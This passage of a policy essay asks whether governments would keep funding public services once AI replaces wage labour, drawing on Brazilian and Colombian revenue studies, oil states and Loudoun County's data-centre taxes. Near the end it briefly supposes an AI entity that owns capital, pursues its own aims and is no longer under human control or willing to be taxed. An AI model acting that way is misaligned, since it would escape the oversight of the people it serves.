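The programme raised tax revenue by about R$10 per resident, or 10%. An increase of that size paid for 4% to 5% more classrooms and improved school equipment. By her calculation, councils could have added 0.73 classrooms per 1,000 school-age children if they had spent all the extra tax on education. They added 0.32 to 0.45, which suggests that about half the money went to schools. An equal increase in grants added no classrooms.

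The councils that joined the programme were larger and richer than average, but the same difference appeared in a small group that had both kinds of increase. The difference was smaller in towns with a local radio station. This fits the idea that voters notice a tax increase but may not hear about a grant, though towns with radio stations probably differ in other ways too.

Neither source of money clearly increased the number of health units. Some of the grant money might have gone to sewage, street lighting or transport, for which there were no data. Litschig and Morrison had earlier found that the same type of grant improved schooling and literacy in the 1980s. Those grants were as much as 2.5% of local GDP, compared with less than 0.3% in Gadenne's period, and towns had much less other revenue in the 1980s. Outside money can evidently improve services, at least where a council starts with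 very little.

### Colombian taxes and royalties

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared local taxes with oil royalties in 969 Colombian municipalities from 2005 to 2011. Colombian law gave royalties an advantage in this comparison, because municipalities had to spend at least 75% of them on education, health, water and sanitation until they met certain targets, but could spend most of their property tax on whatever they liked.

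Martínez needed changes in tax and royalty revenue that local politicians had not caused. For taxes, he used updates of the official property register, which raise the taxable value of homes. A national institute carries out the updates and largely decides when each town gets one. He checked thirty local characteristics, including elections, crime and other revenue, and only one changed systematically around the time of an update. For royalties, he used changes in the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to influence. When the price rose, towns that already received large royalties gained the most.

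An extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident, about $4 at 2004 exchange rates, raised school enrolment by 1.4% and improved an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount of oil royalties had almost no effect on either. Neither source of revenue affected infant mortality. Property taxes also improved services in towns that received oil royalties, so those towns were capable of spending money well.

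The effect on water seems large for so little money. An update raised property tax by about 6,000 pesos per resident and increased the chance that a town's water was safe to drink by 7.6 percentage points. In a typical municipality of 13,000 people, the extra tax comes to roughly $30,000 a year, which could pay for chlorine and regular testing but not a new treatment plant. Residents who have just received a higher tax bill might also complain more about the water. Martínez found hints that protests over local services became more common when property taxes rose and less common when royalties rose, but the difference could be due to chance.

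Extra royalties also made a disciplinary agency more likely to prosecute the mayor and other senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office.

Oil can affect a town through more than its budget. Higher oil prices attracted newcomers and guerrillas, although Martínez's results hardly changed when he accounted for this. Carreri and Dube (2017) found that price rises reduced competition in local elections, partly because armed groups wanted control of places with oil money. Where armed groups influence who becomes mayor, the failure to maintain services may have little to do with who pays taxes.

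Evidence also conflicts on whether towns with oil money tax their residents less, which is the first step in the theory. Castaneda found that municipalities collected less tax if a legal reform had increased their royalties, and more if it had cut them. But Carreri and Dube found no effect of oil prices on tax revenue. Good administration may explain some of the variation. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) found that oil and mining municipalities made more effort to collect taxes if they had efficient administrations.

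### Does oil make countries authoritarian?

If oil frees governments from relying on residents' taxes, oil-rich countries should become less democratic. Many are dictatorships, but a poor dictatorship with few other industries will depend on oil even if oil did not shape its politics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic.

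Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such a long period hides a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and kept most of the profit themselves. According to Andersen and Ross, oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after that. This reply fits the theory well, since oil cannot free a government from taxing people if the profits go to someone else. But it relies on a shorter period, in which it is harder to separate the effect of oil from everything else that changed.

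Neither side measured public services such as clinics or water pipes. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right that oil does not cause dictatorship, oil-rich governments might still neglect their residents. A dictatorship can also provide good services, as Oman does.

### Equatorial Guinea, Oman and Norway

Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea to show how differently oil-rich autocracies can turn out. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from oil and other resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89, even though most of that region was far poorer.

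The two countries also differ in infrastructure. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that about two-thirds of Equatorial Guinea's residents have at least basic drinking water and sanitation, while in Oman over 90% have basic water and almost everyone has basic sanitation. Yet Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Equatorial Guinea's government had spent around 80% of its budget on large infrastructure projects in 2008 and 2011, the years with available figures, and only 2% to 3% on health and education. The government has also built a new capital in the rainforest.

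Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to the threats the rulers faced. They argue that an autocrat with oil money will usually keep it within a small circle unless he could lose power by neglecting the population. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and quickly expanded public services.

Norway has nearly universal water and sanitation, and only a little over 2 in 1,000 children die before age five. It was already a stable democracy with a competent, fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. It also never stopped taxing its residents, and if oil provides about 30% of state revenue, the other 70% comes from other sources. Norwegian households pay for their water and sewers mostly through municipal fees, which by law cannot exceed the cost of the service. Norway therefore shows that a good government can remain good after finding oil, but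 not how such a government would behave if it no longer needed its residents' money.

### Who the Gulf states leave out

Gulf monarchies reserve many of their benefits for citizens. Oman, for example, gives citizens plots of land for housing. About two-fifths of Oman's residents are foreigners, as are nearly nine in ten in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many foreign labourers live in crowded housing provided by their employers and depend on those employers for their right to stay. Kuwait has around 100,000 stateless people, known as Bidoon, many of whom have difficulty getting public services even though their families have lived there for generations.

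Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf, including building and repairing the infrastructure, yet citizens receive far more from the state. This counts against the claim that states look after whoever is economically useful. Employers can replace a foreign labourer with another from abroad, much as Appalachian mine owners could replace a miner, but a ruler cannot replace his citizens this way. The citizens' position gives some hope to people who lose their jobs to AI, provided that they are citizens of the state that collects the revenue.

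### Would AI revenue have the same effect?

Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, even if it hires some of them abroad, and a ruler whose soldiers have families in the slums has to consider how they will react to an order to shoot. AI could replace all of these workers, including the soldiers. Oil also runs out, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, but a government that lives on AI would have no such deadline.

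They accept that fear of revolt made some Gulf rulers generous, but do not expect this to protect people for long. A ruler can take the benefits back once the danger has passed, and AI could make later revolts easier to prevent. This problem seems more serious in autocracies than in countries where people can vote out the government.

One critic objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the essays' examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the resource curse. Drago and Laine replied by citing the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that countries with the same main export develop similar state institutions unless they had built a strong state before the export began. They also cited nineteenth-century Peru, where money from guano, the bird droppings that Europe bought as fertiliser, let the government abolish a tax in 1855 and put off modernising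 the rest. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they have the same weakness as the comparison between Norway and the Congo. The Brazilian and Colombian studies are better evidence that the source of revenue matters, but they measure the effect of extra money in towns that kept other sources of revenue. Even in the 25 Brazilian municipalities with the most oil per person, royalties made up only about 30% of revenue.

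Another critic thought such economic pressures act slowly and people are more likely to lose power through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter to the economy. If so, countries with strong institutions would have less time than Norway's history suggests, because those institutions would come under attack while the economy was changing.

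The analogy also assumes that governments would collect the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil changed politics only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI companies might keep most of their profits, as oil companies did before the 1970s. Such a government would be short of money and would depend on the companies rather than being independent. It might then maintain the infrastructure the companies asked for and have little money left for the rest.

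Gadenne's and Martínez's results suggest that residents get better services if they pay part of the cost in local taxes. Most residents in both studies had their own incomes to tax. A town where few people earned wages could still tax the benefits or dividends they received, but it is unclear whether residents would watch that money as closely as money they had earned.

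## Loudoun County, where data centres fund public services

Loudoun County, Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., has 49 million square feet of data centres, the highest concentration in the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia*. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that they should bring the county $1.3 billion in taxes this year. Like an oil state, Loudoun gets much of its income from an industry that employs few of its residents, but it spends a lot of the money on schools, roads and libraries.

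Estimates of the county's dependence on data centres vary because they use different totals. Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, puts their share of the general fund, which pays for most day-to-day services, at 38% in his slide deck *Workloads Watts Where They Land Data Center Shifts* (2025). Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026) reports almost 40% of tax revenue. Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group that works from county figures, gives 45% of local taxes in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). In fiscal 2017, data centres' share of the general fund was 14%, according to the group's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023).

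### How the county taxes a building full of computers

The county taxes the building and the computers separately. It charges $0.805 a year per $100 of assessed value on real property, and a data centre pays the same rate as a house. The assessed value includes the building's fixtures, according to *Taxation Data Centers* (2023), a VALTA training presentation for Virginia's local tax officials.

The rate on computers, server racks and cabling is $4.15 per $100, more than five times as high. By 1 March each year, a company has to declare the equipment it had in the county on 1 January and what it originally paid for it, including shipping and installation. The county then taxes a percentage of that cost, which is supposed to approximate what the equipment would sell for, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

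The percentage falls as the equipment ages. The table shows the tax on computers that cost $50 million, using the 2026 schedule in *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a guide by the tax consultancy DMA.

| Tax year after purchase | Share of cost taxed | Tax on $50 million of computers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $1,245,000 |
| Second | 45% | $933,750 |
| Third | 30% | $622,500 |
| Fourth | 15% | $311,250 |
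| Fifth | 10% | $207,500 |
| Sixth and later | 5% | $103,750 |

Suppose the owner of a hypothetical 200,000-square-foot data centre buys $50 million of computers every year and scraps each batch after six years. In any year the owner has one batch of each age, so the tax on the computers is the sum of the last column, about $3.4 million. Rizer gives an average assessed value of $858 per square foot for data centres, so the building would be assessed at about $172 million and add $1.4 million in tax. The owner of an office building of the same size, at the average of $182 per square foot, would owe about $290,000 on the building.

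The proportions seem to be similar across the county. Taxable commercial property is worth $68 billion, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County real estate assessments available online*, and Loudoun Coalition says data centres make up 71% of business property. If both figures cover the same buildings, the tax on data-centre buildings is about $390 million. Most of the other $900 million or so must come from equipment.

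### What the money pays for

Data centres are profitable for a county because they need few public services. A new housing estate brings children who need schools, and residents who use parks, libraries and clinics. A finished data centre needs fire protection and some road maintenance, but has few employees. PFM's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), a consultants' study for neighbouring Prince William County, also counted the taxes data-centre employees pay and the services they use. Including employees makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the result less than it would for an office because so few people work in each data centre.

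Schools are the county's largest expense. For fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, the county adopted a $5.4 billion budget, including $2.1 billion to run the schools, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The schools received the full $105 million increase they had requested. Loudoun Coalition reports that data-centre taxes are rising by 14%, or about $160 million if they reach $1.3 billion, so that growth alone could have covered the schools' increase.

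Rizer credits data centres with helping to pay for 36 new schools over 15 years and $1 billion of road building, according to SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. In the Brazilian oil towns, by contrast, extra money produced few measurable improvements. Much like Norway, Loudoun was already rich and had a functioning government before its boom, so its success doesn't show that other places would spend data-centre money as well.

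Homeowners benefit through lower property tax rates. Loudoun's rate has fallen from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805. Neighbouring Fairfax County charges $1.12, according to Burke Connection's *Board of Supervisors Approves FY27 Budget Markup*. Arlington charges $1.053, according to Arlington County's *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026). The owner of a $750,000 house pays $6,038 in Loudoun and $8,400 in Fairfax. Fairfax also expects a $214 million shortfall for the county and its schools in fiscal 2028, according to Fairfax County's *Budget forecast projects $214 million shortfall for county and schools* (2026).

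Long-term residents have saved less than the fall in Loudoun's tax rate suggests, because home values rose at the same time. The average homeowner's tax bill will go up by $141 in 2026 even though the rate stays the same.

### Revenue that depends on new computers

Because computers lose their taxable value so quickly, the county depends on companies to keep buying new ones. If the owner of the invented data centre stopped buying but kept the old machines running, the equipment tax would fall by a third in the first year, from $3.4 million to $2.3 million. After three years it would be about $0.9 million.

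Even a delay of a year or two has upset the county's budget. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes a year in which the county overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to electricity grid problems. The next year's forecast was more cautious and turned out too low. Bacon's Rebellion's *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs* points out that companies can also leave a finished building empty until they need it. They would still owe tax on it, but in the example this would be less than a third of the full bill.

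Long-range forecasts have been even less reliable. Around 2020 the county projected that equipment taxes alone would raise $1.37 billion in fiscal 2026, with a low scenario of $1.06 billion, according to NetChoice, a technology trade association. If equipment now brings in about $900 million, even the low scenario was too high. Revenue from the tax has still grown greatly, but a county that had borrowed against the central forecast would struggle to repay the debt.

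Growth may also end because the county runs out of places to build. Janney (2026), in *Beyond Loudoun*, describes how tighter rules, local opposition and a shortage of land are sending developers elsewhere. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, and Megan Bourke, its budget director, told Marketplace how the county might deal with lower revenue. Bourke said it could raise other revenue or cut spending.

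### What the county has done about the risk

In April 2023 Loudoun Coalition criticised the county for a "spend it all" approach and for having no plan to manage the risk. Later that year the Board of Supervisors, the county's elected council, created a reserve called the Revenue Stabilization Fund. For fiscal 2026 the county executive proposed adding $47.7 million to an earlier $80 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. That would bring the total to about $128 million, or about a tenth of a year's data-centre revenue, which is roughly the county's target.

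That would cover a forecasting error but not a long slump. If companies throughout the county stopped buying computers, equipment tax revenue would probably fall by a quarter to a third in the first year, or $225 million to $300 million. The reserve would cover about half of that loss, and the next year's loss would be larger. Wertz describes the fund as protection against "blips in the budget" caused by a wrong estimate.

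The county is also using more of the money for construction. Compared with the plan adopted two years earlier, its six-year building programme uses $347 million more in local taxes and only $64 million more in debt, according to Loudoun Coalition. This is a sensible use of income that may not last, since the county can postpone a new road more easily than it can dismiss teachers. Paying with taxes instead of debt also leaves it with less interest to pay if revenue falls. But new schools and libraries need staff and repairs. The county added 188 jobs in fiscal 2027, many of them for new buildings.

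Loudoun Coalition describes a wider strategy of slowing spending growth each year and returning to revenue growth led by homeowners. That shift will be difficult because data centres currently provide 69% of the growth in tax revenue. Residential property values rose only 2% in 2026, compared with 31% for commercial and industrial property.

The county has kept its triple-A credit ratings, and rating agencies praised its "diverse tax base", according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Bond agencies reaffirm Loudoun's triple-A ratings*. That description is surprising for a county that depends so much on one industry. Moody's Ratings (2025), writing about Prince William, warned that data-centre revenue is probably more volatile than other sources. Loudoun's bondholders may still be fairly safe because the county could raise taxes on some of the richest households in the country.

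### The rest of Virginia gives up sales tax

Since 2010 Virginia has exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax if the owner invests enough and creates enough jobs. The exemption cost about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with an original projection of $1.54 million a year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. The committee wants the state to end the exemption and spend the revenue on things like schools and transport.

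Loudoun collects the property tax on a new server, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. Residents of Tazewell County, the Virginia coal county with the old company camps, share the loss of state revenue but receive none of Loudoun's property tax.

Opponents told The Bond Buyer, where Sowers's article appeared, that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. Whether this is true depends on which counties' taxes they count. The exemption's $1.6 billion cost is more than Loudoun's $1.3 billion in property tax, but the exemption covers the whole state, and other counties also collect property tax from data centres.

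Supporters reply that most of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. SDI Alliance quotes a 2019 report by the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which estimated the share at 90%. If that were still true, ending the exemption would eventually recover only about a tenth of its apparent cost, or $160 million a year, and Loudoun would lose a great deal of property tax. But the estimate predates the AI boom. Companies that already own buildings and power connections in Loudoun would probably still replace many of their computers there.

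Rizer argues that companies invested more than $200 billion in Virginia largely because of the exemption, so the state should keep its word, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The industry also points to jobs. A handout favourable to data centres, published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, cites JLARC's 2024 estimate that they support 74,000 jobs in Virginia and add $9.1 billion to its GDP. But many of these jobs are in construction and would disappear if building stopped.

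In 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption to raise $1.9 billion for the state and local governments. The proposal delayed the state budget. The compromise kept the exemption but added the first statewide tax in the US on data centres' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million.

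Unlike the county's equipment tax, this tax doesn't bring in less as computers age, though it would if they became more efficient. It resembles the coal royalty, which was based on tons rather than on the price of the mine's machines. The Loudoun Chamber, a business association, objects that lawmakers added the tax to the budget at the last minute and that other industries will now worry about sudden changes too.

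### Electricity, land and housing

CBS News, citing county data, reports that electricity use in the county rose by 240% in five years. The grid could not always keep up, and in 2022 the utility paused new connections for data centres in part of the county.

Large new customers can lower household bills if the grid has spare capacity, because they share its fixed costs. They can raise bills if the utility has to build power plants and transmission lines and spreads the cost across all its customers. JLARC found in 2024 that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates, a finding the industry often cites. But it also projected that by 2040 rising demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the generation and transmission costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

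That would come to between $168 and $444 a year. A Loudoun homeowner who saves $2,362 in property tax compared with Fairfax would still be better off. A household elsewhere in Dominion's territory would pay the higher electricity bill without the tax saving. If AI companies later needed less power, customers might also have to keep paying for plants and lines that were no longer needed, as they do with gas pipes.

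Data centres occupy less than 3% of Loudoun's land, so they have taken up little of the space for homes. Their developers can still outbid other buyers for land near power lines and fibre cables. By Rizer's figures, the average data centre is worth more than three times as much per square foot as the next most valuable type of commercial building. A landowner with offers from developers of both would usually accept the data-centre developer's, unless county zoning forbade data centres there. In a memo to the supervisors, county staff recommended considering such a ban along the Route 7 corridor (Loudoun County, 2022).

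Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* reports that county leaders recognise that unchecked growth could cause housing shortages. It is unclear how much data centres have raised house prices. Much of the land they use is zoned for industry and would not have become housing, while the county's prosperity and low taxes also attract buyers. Part of the benefit of a low tax rate probably goes to people who already owned homes when the rate fell, since later buyers pay more for those homes.

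The county uses some of its revenue to offset this. Its Housing Fund will receive $29 million in fiscal 2027 for affordable homes, up from the $17.3 million proposed a year earlier.

### Residents can still say no

Opposition to data centres has grown even though residents receive so much of the money. Ben Keethler, who bought his home in 2014 for its view of farmland, told CBS News that he now overlooks a data centre under construction. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop new data centres.

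If all of the county's roughly 150,000 households paid that much, the county would raise $225 million, about a sixth of what data centres bring in. That would offset a year or two of slower growth but fall far short of replacing the industry's revenue.

In September 2026 the supervisors delayed a vote on ending an exception to the county's newer rules. Ending it would have stopped 23 planned data centres (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*).

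Voters elsewhere were more decisive on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

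These results suggest that residents have not yet lost their influence to AI companies. But blocking a data centre is easier than making its owner pay for a clinic. A town that refuses a data centre also gives up the tax revenue it would bring, and most of these voters could afford that because they had other sources of income.

In Prince William County, residents are instead getting more money out of data centres. In 2026 the county raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100 and lowered its rate on homes, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a county supervisor's newsletter. The higher rate would cost the owner of the invented data centre about $290,000 a year. It is too early to tell whether companies will buy fewer computers there as a result.

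### Would Loudoun still spend on people without wages?

Loudoun's supervisors have a reason to spend on residents, who elect them. The companies that own the data centres can't vote, but they can donate to campaigns and threaten to invest elsewhere. Residents who lost their jobs could still vote, so supervisors would at first still have this reason to spend on them. It might even grow stronger, since unemployed residents would need more from the county. In the longer run, it would depend on the county still being able to tax the companies.

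Another reason is that Virginia law requires counties to help pay for public schools. The state calculates each county's share from its property values, residents' incomes and taxable sales. If incomes fell, the formula would shift more of the cost to the state. But Virginia gets most of its general revenue from income tax, so the state would be short of money at the same time. The duty to run schools would remain, but the state could lower the standard or change the formula.

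PFM notes that Virginia counties can levy only the taxes that the state allows, so Loudoun would need the state's permission to replace lost revenue with a tax on AI.

Residents' wealth matters most when data-centre revenue falls. In fiscal 2026, one cent on the real property tax rate raised $17.3 million, and it should raise about $19 million now. To replace $300 million, the county would have to raise the rate from $0.805 to about $0.96, which is still below Arlington's. If it had to replace all $1.3 billion and had no data-centre buildings to tax, it would need a rate of about $1.70, and the tax on a $750,000 house would be about $12,700.

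Many residents could pay the first increase today, and some could pay the second. If they lost their wages, even the current bill of $6,038 could force some to sell their homes, and prices would fall as more homes went on sale. The county would then need its data centres more and could lose bargaining power over the companies that run them. These companies replace most of their computers within a few years and can install the new ones in another county. Loudoun could raise its equipment tax rate only until moving became cheaper than staying, even if residents voted for a higher rate.

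## Proposals for paying in an automated economy

Companies can leave a county like Loudoun more easily than they can leave a country, so most proposals for paying in an automated economy rely on national governments. A government that raises the money must then turn it into working sewers and clinics, and people disagree about how to do that as much as about the taxes.

### Why taxes on wages would raise less

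Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes a government should rely on as machines take over work. They start with the most that a tax on wages could raise. A higher rate takes more of each dollar earned but also leads people to work less, so revenue peaks at some rate below 100%. In their model,

maximum wage-tax revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

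where ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls.

Suppose ε is 0.5. With a labour share of 60%, a government could collect up to 46% of output from wages, well above the 25% or so that American governments now raise from all taxes. With a labour share of 29%, the maximum is about 25%, and would require a tax rate of 87%. With a labour share of 10%, even a 95% tax would raise only 9.5% of output, and revenue approaches zero as the labour share does.

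These are shares of output, so if the economy grew fast enough, wage taxes could bring in as many dollars as before even as the labour share collapsed. Korinek and Lockwood accept that total wages could rise or fall, but they expect governments to want revenue from other sources either way, because inequality would grow.

### Why consumption taxes come first

A tax on spending also reaches people who live off shares. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as a tax of c ÷ (1 + c) on wages and on everything people already own. With a 25% tax, for example, $1 worth of goods costs $1.25, so a fifth of every dollar people spend goes to the government, whether it comes from wages or savings.

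Unlike a tax on investment returns, a consumption tax does not penalise people for waiting to spend their money. Someone who invests $100 at 5% a year has $704 after forty years. A 25% consumption tax reduces what she can buy by a fifth, whether she spends the $100 now or the $704 later. A 20% tax on each year's returns would not affect her if she spent the money now, but would leave her with almost a third less after forty years. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want to leave ordinary returns untaxed as long as a consumption tax can raise enough revenue. They make an exception for *rents*, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, such as a monopoly's extra profits. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, if it can tell them apart from ordinary returns.

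By one estimate, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes. A household that bought $20,000 worth of goods would pay $7,500, and one that bought $1 million worth would pay $375,000. If the government distributed part of the revenue equally, the poorer household could receive more than it paid in tax.

The tax would also work in countries without AI companies of their own, because they can tax their residents' purchases from companies abroad. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average OECD country over ten years. Tax revenue is roughly flat in the best case and falls by up to 15% in the worst, or by up to 28% after paying to support displaced workers. One reason is that much of the profit may go to companies abroad, where the country cannot tax it.

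A town could not raise the money itself if its residents had lost their wages and the shareholders lived elsewhere. A national government would have to collect the money and pass it on, so the town would depend on grants. In Gadenne's study of Brazil, grants did not increase the number of classrooms.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that governments will probably need to tax consumption more, but sees this as a modest change because most rich countries already have a value-added tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, rejects tax policies designed for outlandish AI scenarios but also favours shifting taxes towards consumption, which he argues makes sense however AI develops.

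### Taxing capital that AI reinvests

A consumption tax raises little if people consume hardly any of what machines produce. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which an AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. It might belong to a few people who already have everything they want, or it might pursue its own aims. People then receive only what the government collects from it in tax.

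The government faces the same problem as someone harvesting a growing forest. A high tax gives people more now but shrinks the stock that will produce all later revenue. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is

tax rate = 1 − β

where β is the weight that people give to well-being next year compared with this year. With the common estimate of 0.96, the rate is 4%. Faster growth does not change the answer, because two effects cancel out. Growth makes it more rewarding to leave capital untouched, but it also makes people richer in the future, when they will need the extra money less.

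This 4% is a share of the whole capital stock, including that year's growth, so it takes much more than a 4% tax on profits would. If capital grew by 20% a year before tax, the government would take 4.8% of the opening stock in the first year, almost a quarter of the growth. The remaining capital would still grow by about 15% a year.

The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer a steady standard of living. If they care more about having enough now than the simplest version assumes, the best rate in one of the paper's examples is about 11%. At that rate, the government starts with more than two and a half times as much revenue as under the lower rate, but capital grows by only about 7% a year. After about fourteen years, annual revenue would be higher under the lower rate. Some water mains and clinics would not last that long without repairs, so a town that needed help immediately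 would do better under the higher rate.

In the model, capital cannot leave the country and AI cannot lobby against the tax. Weinzierl asks why an AI that humans no longer controlled would "allow" them to tax it. He thinks that if humans were still in charge, taxing capital would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. He also thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which could be worth more than the investment the taxes discourage.

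### Token, robot and compute taxes

Many politicians want to tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood sort these proposals by whether the tax falls on something people consume or something businesses use to produce other things.

| Tax | What it would tax | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images and video that people get from AI for their own use | As wages shrink |
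| Robot services tax | Services that robots sell to households, such as cleaning | As wages shrink |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly once AI absorbs most resources |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware or its use in production | Mainly once AI absorbs most resources |

A token is the small unit of data in which AI models process text. The order in the table matters for human infrastructure because utilities will use machines too. A tax on robots that dig trenches would make sewers more expensive to repair, and residents would probably pay the difference through their bills. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares taxing compute now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which would owe such a tax but had no say in the analysis. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the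 wrong answer* also warns of slower innovation and smaller productivity gains.

There is an argument for taxing robots early. Bill Gates says the present tax system encourages companies to replace people, because it taxes workers more heavily than machines. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on labour-saving technology could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but only until machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people.

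A House bill from 2026 would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and care. A tax on all AI revenue would also fall on AI that businesses use in production. But it would raise money from companies that report no profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Like the coal royalty, the tax would also keep raising money after machines had replaced the workers.

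A 3% tax would have to apply to about $5.8 trillion of AI revenue to cover the $173 billion that American governments spend on water and wastewater each year. The bill's tax rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%, but the official unemployment rate, and therefore the tax, could stay low if many people gave up looking for work.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, object that lawmakers have started to choose a tax before deciding what it is for. If a tax is meant to slow automation, it raises less money when it succeeds, because companies automate less. A tax meant to pay for infrastructure such as pipes should bring in more as machines do more of the work.

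### Public funds and shares for everyone

A government could own part of the machine economy instead of taxing it. Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the federal government a 50% stake in the leading AI companies, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026). In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth does little harm to investment, because the investment has already happened. Korinek and Lockwood doubt that this works in practice, since investors would fear a second tax.

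They prefer *sovereign wealth funds*, state-owned investment funds that could buy AI shares with tax revenue. Such a fund pays little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI transforms the economy, which is when revenue from wage taxes would shrink. But a fund that spent 5% of its value each year would need about $3.5 trillion to cover American water and wastewater alone. A half stake in companies worth $7 trillion would be enough, but unprofitable companies pay no dividends, so at first the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money.

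Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company promises in advance to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. The clause is easy to introduce because the company agrees to it. But it raises little money if the company reinvests everything and never reports a large profit.

*Universal Basic Capital* would give every citizen shares in AI companies. Rich people already have income from capital. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, cites federal figures showing that the richest fifth of American households received an average of $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. If citizens could sell their shares, some would sell them to pay off a debt and then have no income from them when the next bill arrived. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the shares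 would then work much like a public fund that pays dividends.

### Alaska's choice between dividends and schools

Alaska has had a public fund, the Permanent Fund, for fifty years. The state constitution requires Alaska to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The fund was worth over $86.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages it. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the fund's annual dividend to residents, wanted them to have a personal reason to defend the fund from politicians.

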